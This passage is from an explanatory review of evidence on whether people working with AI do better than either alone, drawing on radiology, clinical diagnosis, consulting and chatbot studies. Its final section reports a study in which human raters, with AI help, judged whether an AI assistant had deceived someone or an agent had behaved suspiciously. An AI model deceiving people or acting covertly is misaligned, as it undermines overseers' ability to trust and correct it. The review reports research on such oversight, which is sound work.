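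The same calculation suggests that impairment is more common where the person is stronger than the AI (about 29% of effects) than where the AI is stronger (about 10%). That matches the invented examples, where only the weak AI made the person worse. The pattern is similar in the 2026 update, where teams using generative AI beat the person by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was.

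These shares may be too low. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over the person alone, possibly because small experiments in which the AI made people worse are less likely to be published. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared the team with the better of the person or the AI alone. They note that many researchers and journals seem interested mainly in whether the AI helps the person, which would explain the difference.

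### How far the averages can guide a decision

The results vary far more between experiments than chance would produce. I², which estimates the share of that variation not due to sampling error, exceeds 92% for both comparisons in both analyses. With the 2024 variance, the true score against the better of the two could plausibly lie between about −2.4 and +1.9 in a new setting. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular hospital or company. MIT Sloan quotes Vaccaro's advice that organisations may be overestimating their current systems and should measure how well they work.

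The usual experiment also differs from a job. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition with such feedback. Participants in the other studies had little chance to find out how good the AI was, or how good they were themselves.

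With feedback, teams scored an average of +0.12 relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, compared with −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak. That evidence is stronger among studies that explained the AI's answers, where the average was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. However, only 24 effects came from studies with both explanations and feedback, and no study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Berger and colleagues may be right that the literature underestimates what teams can do, but many workers get late or unreliable feedback, if they get any.

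In both meta-analyses, comparisons between studies can be confounded by other differences between the experiments. For example, experiments that split the work between the person and the AI may also have easier tasks, better software or more careful designers. The researchers tested each feature of the experiments separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the results of the 2026 update as exploratory.

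Division of labour is the feature that bears most directly on the proposal to split the work. In 2024 there were only four effects from three experiments, with an average of +0.22 that was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three:

- Lee and colleagues had physical therapists give feedback on an AI's analysis of a patient, after which the AI made the assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87% and the combination 93%.
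- Hemmer and colleagues let a model keep the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and send the rest to a person. Accuracy was 67% for people, 75% for the AI and 84% for the combination.
- Lai and colleagues had an AI draft summaries that people then edited. People working alone scored 5.8 out of 7, the AI 4.7 and the combination 5.5.

The summaries are a case of impairment because people wrote better ones without the AI's draft. People still had to check the AI's work, as they would with an AI-drafted radiology report, so this was a weaker form of division of labour than sorting the images beforehand. In the 2026 update, division of labour was associated with larger gains over the person alone (p = 0.005) and better scores relative to the better of the person and the AI (p = 0.031). This gives some support for splitting the work, but a p-value of 0.031 is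 weak evidence when researchers have tested many features.

The effect of explaining the AI's answers is less consistent. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made almost no difference, with teams beating the person alone by 0.62 when they had explanations and 0.65 when they didn't. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over the person alone. Chatbots may give more useful explanations than earlier systems did, or the studies that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

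Finally, most experiments measure average performance, but many organisations keep a person involved to prevent rare disasters. One of the referees for Nature Human Behaviour argued that an error rate of 1%, or even 0.1%, can cripple a software system, and that a person who catches such errors is worth having even if she slows the work. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and, like Agarwal and colleagues, would weight errors by how serious they are. A hospital that worries about one missed cancer in a thousand scans would learn little from an experiment with 30 cases per person.

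## What radiologists do with machine advice

Breast screening provides the large samples needed to study rare errors, and US clinics used software to help read mammograms long before modern AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software highlights suspicious regions on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

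In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. NEJM Clinician reports that after those seven introduced CAD, their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly clears, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which is 30 more false alarms per thousand women without cancer. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* adds that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the rate of cancer detection stayed the same. Overall accuracy fell, so CAD made the radiologists' readings worse.

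The rarity of cancer helps explain the result. Only about one mammogram in 180 came from a woman who was diagnosed with cancer within the year. Unless the software was extremely selective, most of its marks must have fallen on healthy tissue. A radiologist who acted on even a small share of them would have recalled many healthy women.

Later studies found less harm but still no benefit. In an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006, also summarised by NEJM Clinician, specificity fell by only half a percentage point, and sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists catch, did not change. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) examined more than 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington's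 *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* gives the study's sensitivity as 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and its specificity as 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it.

None of these studies assigned CAD at random. The facilities and radiologists that used it may have differed from the others, so the two-point gap in sensitivity does not prove that CAD made radiologists miss cancers. But CAD was in use on most US mammograms before anyone had shown that it helped.

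### A randomised experiment with chest X-rays

Modern image classifiers can read images better than many of the radiologists they assist, so a team can now do worse than either the AI or the radiologist alone. Agarwal and colleagues tested both possibilities with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. The radiologists saw chest X-rays in four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both the predictions and the history.

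The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several findings. The radiologists used a slider to give their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or the space between the lungs). Five experienced chest radiologists, who did not otherwise take part, supplied the reference diagnoses.

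The participants had some chance to learn about the AI. They read how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research, saw its output for 50 example patients, and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

Because radiologists differ so much in skill, Agarwal and colleagues compared each one with herself, in three versions of the experiment:

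- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

In the last version, the effect of the AI cannot be separated from the effect of a second look. The other two versions avoid this problem, and the order of their conditions did not noticeably affect the quality of the diagnoses.

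The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. AUC is the probability that a radiologist or AI gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen patient with the finding than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's prediction scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained information that the AI's prediction lacked.

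The radiologists did not achieve this gain. When they saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, so they were not ignoring the AI. Yet their readings came no closer to the reference diagnoses on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average distance from the reference diagnosis by 4.0%. On average, then, the AI did not make the radiologists less accurate, but most would have done better by copying it.

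The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, giving it a probability below 20%, seeing the prediction made radiologists more accurate. When the prediction was in the middle of the range, seeing it made both their probability estimates and their treatment decisions worse. There were too few predictions above 80% to draw a conclusion about their effect.

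Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the radiologist's own unaided reading. The AI improved her accuracy when she had been unsure and reduced it when she had been confident that the finding was absent. This comparison is less reliable because an unaided reading is partly luck. Readings selected for being confident, and mostly right, would tend to look worse on a second attempt even without an AI. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction for a given X-ray is the same whether or not the radiologist sees it.

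### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own view. Their model uses odds, p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25:

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without the AI)

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. The weights b and d describe how much a radiologist counts the AI's evidence and her own. A radiologist who combines everything correctly has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The statistical model also fitted far better under the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as entirely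 new, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, and the AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by four. With the estimated weights, she moves to about 30%. She should have moved to 50% if the AI detected something she missed, but stayed at 20% if it detected only a shadow she had already taken into account. In the second case, underweighting the AI's prediction makes her error smaller, because giving it full weight would have taken her to about 50%. Advice to trust the AI more could therefore make radiologists less accurate on cases where they and the AI share most of their evidence.

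Treating shared evidence as new can make a radiologist change her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives a probability of 30%. By itself, this is evidence for the abnormality, since it is double the usual rate. But a radiologist who has seen a shadow and estimated 60% may have reason to lower her estimate if the AI examined the same shadow and gave only 30%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she raises her estimate instead. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. On average, they raised their probabilities when combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

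Agarwal and colleagues checked the explanation by comparing how strong the AI's evidence looks by itself with how much it adds to what the radiologist already knows, for each reading. The table shows how the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference diagnosis changed when she saw the AI's prediction. A negative number means her probability moved closer to the diagnosis.

| The AI's evidence by itself, compared with what it adds | Share of readings | Change in distance |
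|---|---|---|
| Same direction, looks no stronger than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Same direction, looks stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, sum to almost exactly zero. This pattern fits the double-counting explanation, but random variation in the unaided readings may exaggerate the pattern, because those readings partly determine the groups.

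Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This result does not fit another possible explanation, that they fear being sued for a missed finding and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them.

The model's exact form is more doubtful. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. People changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted a firm opinion, and less when they had been unsure. The kind of model Agarwal and colleagues use predicts nearly the reverse, and it fitted the data worse than two alternatives. The participants saw only which answer the AI rated more likely, whereas the radiologists saw probabilities, so the result may not apply to them. Still, 0.26 is best read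 as a rough summary of behaviour in the radiology experiment.

### Assigning cases to the radiologist, the AI or both

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each case, given how people actually behaved. For every value of the AI's prediction s, they chose among the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI by finding the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × V(s) + C

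The dollar cost of a missed diagnosis is m. V(s) is the expected harm from wrong decisions given prediction s, measured in missed diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm counts about half as much as a miss. C is the cost of the radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per patient, or zero when the AI decides alone.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should be involved in more cases, up to 51%. In most of those cases, they should not see the AI's prediction. The assignment with the fewest harmful errors is more accurate than having radiologists read everything unaided, and it saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

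If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they would never need to work without the AI's prediction. Even with a missed diagnosis priced at $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would only repeat its decision on those cases.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated this assignment directly from how well each arrangement performed, not from the estimates of b and d, so doubts about their model of belief don't affect it. A bigger limitation is that they consider one finding at a time. In practice, a radiologist checks an X-ray for many things. If the AI decides only whether there is an opacity, she still has to read the scan for everything else, which removes most of the time saving. The calculation suits cases where the treating doctor has asked about one specific finding or where the AI can clear the whole scan.

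### Expert opinion and biopsy results

All these results measure agreement with a panel of five experts, not whether the patient had the disease. A finding counted as present if the experts, on average, put its probability above 50%. If radiologists tend to share certain mistakes, the panel could make them too, and a participant who correctly followed the AI would then be marked wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that for most chest findings there is no better reference than the expert panel. Many findings have no definitive test. Where there is one, doctors mostly order it for patients whose scans already looked suspicious, so using only tested patients would distort the sample. The panel members also had the clinical history, which the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a lower threshold, with the experts' average probability in place of a yes/no answer, with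 only the clear-cut cases, and with a reference based on the other participants' readings. The conclusions held each time, so a few borderline cases do not drive the result. Errors that most radiologists share could still affect it, because all of these references are based on radiologists' opinions.

Cancer studies can check radiologists' readings against biopsies. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, first unaided and then, after a month's break, with an AI. Biopsies confirmed the 250 cancers, and biopsies or two years of follow-up confirmed that the other women were free of cancer.

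| Readers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| Senior residents | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| Consultants | 82.3% | 83.9% |

The gains were statistically significant for both groups of residents but not for consultants. No group improved significantly on AUC, which does not depend on where a reader draws the line between suspicious and normal. The two groups of residents reached AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 with the AI, compared with 0.93 for the AI alone. As is typical of the pooled experiments, the residents did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The comparison with a clinic is limited because every radiologist used the AI in the second round, after practising on the same images, and because half of the women had cancer.

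Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, found no significant gain from AI assistance. Six readers of varying experience examined prostate scans from 100 men, 26 of whom had biopsy-confirmed clinically significant cancer. They scored each scan alone and then immediately again with a commercial AI. AUC was 0.86 without the AI and 0.87 with it.

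The readers changed only 35 of their 600 scores, and they did not choose the changes well. They lowered a suspicious score in 15 readings, five of which were of men with significant cancer. They raised a low score in eight readings, only one of which was of a man with significant cancer. These numbers are too small to prove harm, and, as in the knee MRI study, readers had committed to a score before they saw the AI's output. For three-dimensional mammography, the 2026 meta-analysis *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* likewise reports no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists.

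In both biopsy-based studies, which had a better standard for judging accuracy, the assisted readers did about as well as they had alone, or better. This weakens the case that AI assistance is generally harmful, but it does not show that an accurate AI reliably makes an accurate team.

### Which radiologists gain

In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. If a hospital could tell in advance who would benefit, it could give the AI only to those radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for predictors of benefit in 140 of the participants, across 15 X-ray findings. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who gained. These data therefore give little support to a rule that gives the AI to juniors and withholds it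 from seniors, although the Singapore results point in that direction.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the same experiment with all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Accuracy averaged 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. (Agarwal and colleagues report only 73% correct, but they count decisions about treatment or follow-up for two broad findings. Martin counts whether the stated probability was on the right side of 50%, and includes findings such as rib fractures that most patients do not have.)

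Martin considered radiologists' accuracy without the AI together with their calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched how often she was right. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more from the AI, as one would expect, since they had more errors to correct. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better-calibrated ones gained more. This makes sense if knowing how often you are wrong helps you decide when to defer to the AI.

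The differences are small, however. A radiologist who was one standard deviation better calibrated than another of equal accuracy gained about half a percentage point more. The link with calibration also lost statistical significance in several of Martin's own checks, including one that used a finer measure of calibration. Martin describes the link as an association, so it does not show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would help them use AI. Studies of such training could test this, but the link is a poor basis for choosing which radiologists get the software.

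### Suggestions that are wrong on purpose

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

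These figures do not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without suggestions, so they cannot establish that the AI made them worse. Suppose the most experienced readers would have been right 75% of the time on their own. Good suggestions would then have raised their accuracy by 5 points and bad ones would have lowered it by 29, so the AI would have had to be right in more than 85% of cases to improve their accuracy overall. If their unaided accuracy were lower, that threshold would be lower too. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that evidence of this kind comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

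Radiologists gave an AI's probabilities about a quarter of their proper weight in one experiment but often followed wrong suggestions in another. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference, because a reader can simply accept a suggested rating but has to turn a probability into a judgement. The readers' experience and the difficulty of the cases may also matter. A hospital cannot assume that its radiologists consistently trust AI too much or too little.

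### A rollout in working hospitals

Experiments leave out the consequences for patients and the experience that radiologists build over years. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed the introduction of an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at eight sites of a US health system between 2019 and 2022. Their data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans from before and after the introduction. The AI gave each scan a yes or no and displayed an alert when it detected a clot. For the typical radiologist, nearly all alerts appeared after she had opened the scan, so the AI worked mainly as a second opinion.

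Radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it called negative and 84% of those it called positive. The share of its positive findings they rejected fell early on from 30% to 12%, but the change varied across radiologists. The median radiologist eventually rejected almost none. Among the most sceptical, at the 95th percentile, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% and then rose again to about 50% by the fifth year.

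High overall agreement between radiologists and the AI is less impressive than it sounds, because each called roughly one scan in ten positive, and two readers who did that at random would agree on about 81% of scans. Much of the agreement would probably also have occurred without the AI's advice, since the AI usually assessed scans that radiologists were already reading.

The fall in rejections may reflect learning or complacency. Out of every hundred scans that the AI flagged, radiologists came to accept about 18 that they would earlier have rejected. Learning would mean that they had stopped missing clots in these patients, while complacency would mean that they had started giving patients without clots a diagnosis that usually leads to blood-thinning drugs. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to side with the AI to avoid liability.

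Follow-up scans give limited evidence about who was right when a radiologist and the AI disagreed. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's positive finding and the patient returned within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both found none on the second scan in 54% of cases. These percentages are not reliable error rates, partly because they are based on only about 26 and 48 patients, respectively. Doctors also choose whom to scan again, new clots can form, and treated clots can dissolve, so a later scan cannot establish who was right about the first.

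Death rates were roughly the same before and after the introduction, which is reassuring about large harms but is little evidence about small ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a death rate above 30% for untreated clots and below 10% for treated ones. Even if all 18 extra findings per hundred alerts were real clots that doctors would otherwise have left untreated, accepting them would lower deaths among all scanned patients by only about 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5%. Other changes could easily mask an effect of that size. For example, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period, which also included the COVID-19 pandemic.

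Agreement with the AI also doesn't show what radiologists could still do without it. Researchers have raised this question in colonoscopy by testing doctors after months of routine AI use. To find out whether agreement is good or bad, a hospital needs an independent check on the diagnosis and a comparison group of radiologists who work without the AI.

### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, has both. Its researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which radiologists had AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* brings together the results from its three main reports:

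| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers found between screening rounds, and they serve as a check on what the readers missed. A screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding more slow-growing tumours while dangerous ones still surface later. In MASAI, the interval-cancer rate was slightly lower with AI support. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the rate was not meaningfully worse. The AI did not increase false alarms, unlike CAD in the study by Fenton and colleagues.

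The improvement came with 44% less reading work. The standard is two readings per mammogram, so this means about 1.1 with AI support, and most of the mammograms must have had only one human reader. MASAI is the strongest evidence in radiology that people and an AI can together do better than people alone. Its success is due partly to the AI's advice and partly to a new division of labour, in which the AI replaced much of the second reader's work.

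The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis could account for some of the additional 1.4 cancers per thousand women. MASAI also had no group of women whose mammograms were read by the AI alone, so it can show that the new arrangement performs better than two radiologists, but not whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI.

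## Whether people notice when the assistant is wrong

The software in the radiology studies had the whole scan and returned a mark, a rating or a probability. A chatbot has only what the user decides to tell it about the case, and it replies in fluent prose that includes reasons. Like a radiologist, the user can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, but can also leave out facts that the model needs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls automatic acceptance of the AI's output the dominant failure of human–AI teams. That failure is easy to produce in an experiment, but it does not explain all the losses in medicine.

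### Questions chosen so that the model would fail

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On ordinary consulting tasks, consultants with access to GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work. The researchers gave other consultants a business case they chose to be beyond the model's ability, since solving it required combining figures in a spreadsheet with details in interview notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4.

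This is impairment, but the researchers chose a task on which they expected the model to fail. In the formula for the change from assistance, that choice set p, the share of cases the AI gets right, close to zero. Such an experiment measures how much worse people perform when the AI is wrong, but an employer can't use it to estimate how often the AI will be wrong at work.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used the same approach on a larger scale. They asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose details that online text rarely covers, and they chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got the questions wrong. Stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed on one question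 but often got the others right, so current chatbots would mislead people less often than the experiments suggest, even on these questions.

Access to the model nearly eliminated "I don't know" in all five experiments. In the one with the largest drop, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it. That experiment did not report how many answers were right. The last three did, and when nothing was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. Averaging those three experiments gives roughly this picture:

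| Per 100 questions, with no money at stake | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 9 |
| Declined to answer | 28 | 1 |
| Wrong | 44 | 90 |

The number of wrong answers doubled. Of the 46 additional errors, about 27 replaced an "I don't know" and about 19 replaced a right answer, so counting only right answers would have missed more than half of the increase. In the experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

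Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In some conditions, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When every question came with a reminder of these terms, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. Under the same terms, people without the AI got 27% right. These figures imply an average loss of about 36 cents with the AI and 3 cents without it, although anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question.

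Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know this, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on films has a good reason to answer instead of saying "I don't know". The experiments therefore show that people mostly could not recognise a wrong answer, but not that they were careless. It is still unknown whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the AI is usually right.

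### Two trials in which doctors gained nothing

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late 2023 experiment in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had used the AI scored each case on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

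The ALLIANCE trial tested a newer tool, Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for supporting medical diagnosis. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues gave three published cases of rheumatic disease to 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. The control group could use anything except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports how often the physicians' most likely diagnosis was right and the tool's own score.

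| Trial and measure | Doctors with the AI | Doctors with ordinary resources | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: median score for diagnostic reasoning | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| ALLIANCE: right diagnosis ranked first | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |

In both trials, doctors did about equally well with and without the AI, but for different reasons. In the GPT-4 trial, the model alone scored far above the physicians, but they gained almost nothing from using it. In ALLIANCE, there was little to gain because the tool alone was no more accurate than a doctor with a search engine. Exploratory analyses in ALLIANCE suggested that doctors relied on the tool too much and seldom too little, which is consistent with the doctors and AI together scoring the same as the AI alone. Telling doctors to trust the AI more might have improved accuracy in the GPT-4 trial, but it would not have done so in ALLIANCE.

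ALLIANCE also shows why a trial needs a control group. The doctors gave a first answer before using any resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy then rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. A hospital that only compared its doctors' accuracy before and after using the AI would have credited the AI with the 11-point gain, even though doctors improved about as much with ordinary resources.

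Doctors who used the AI took 94 seconds per case on average, compared with 206 seconds in the control group. The time saved is a benefit if accuracy is the same, but three cases of rare disease cannot establish that for ordinary practice. The doctors were also overconfident, whichever resources they used. Those with the AI were 57% confident on average but were right 33% of the time.

An earlier trial in the same specialty had a better result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found synergy: students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. The students with the model took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 in the control group. Perhaps they used the extra time to check the model's suggestions, while the ALLIANCE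 doctors used the tool to finish sooner, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

It is less clear why the physicians in the earlier trial got so little from GPT-4. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test either explanation, and that its result does not rule out a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better.

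The comparison with the AI alone favoured the AI in two ways. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas nine of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 had used it at most once before. The physicians also had an hour for all the cases and scored nothing for an empty box, which probably helped the AI because it fills in every box in seconds. The AI's score of 92% comes from only three runs on six cases.

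Even if the AI's lead is real, a hospital could not get it by removing the physician, because clinicians wrote the case summaries. They had already questioned and examined the patients and decided which findings to record. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

Members of the public who consult a chatbot have no clinician to prepare the summary. Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to say which kind of care they needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all prominent models in 2024. A fourth group used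 whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

People with a chatbot named a relevant condition less often than the fourth group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. All four groups chose the right kind of care about equally often, 43% of the time overall. On naming conditions, the chatbot users did worse than both people with ordinary resources and the models alone. Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the right answers were lost:

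| Stage | How often a relevant condition appears |
|---|---|
| The model's answer when it receives the full scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| The model's messages in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The first drop, about 26 percentage points on average, occurred before there was any good advice to reject. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

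The second drop was larger, at least 34 points. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant. Someone who picked at random from the models' suggestions would have done almost as well. Participants could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones, so it would be misleading to say they refused good advice.

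The scoring may exaggerate the gap between people and models. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so an answer with more guesses was more likely to count. This cannot account for the whole gap, because the models also did better than their users at choosing the right kind of care, where only one option counted. Their advantage in choosing care was clear for GPT-4o and Command R+ but not for Llama 3.

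Developers would struggle to detect this problem without human participants. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different scenarios than people did. A newer chatbot that asks better questions might recover some of the missing facts, but users would still have to choose among its suggestions.

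### People who check the work of AI systems

AI developers employ people to judge whether a system's output is correct, honest and safe, and increasingly give them AI help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested such help on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters had to decide whether an AI assistant had deceived someone, whether a software agent had behaved suspiciously, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Other items involved factual questions, cultural knowledge, logic puzzles, fair treatment of different groups, or which of two replies a user had preferred.

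The researchers looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70%, and they rejected some on which models were already almost perfect. The AI's errors are therefore more common in this collection than in many real uses. A total of 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the human one. The conditions were:

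- no help;
- a list of up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, in random order and without the model's confidence;
- a set of sub-questions from Gemini 3 Flash, which filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Raters got 62.5% of the items right without help. With help, the total hardly changed, but the result depended strongly on whether the model itself had the right answer:

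| Kind of help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Sub-questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

The formula for the change from assistance reproduces the totals. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items, so the change with the list is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, a loss of 0.8 points. Gemini was right on 63.4%, which gives 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4, a gain of 2.0 points.

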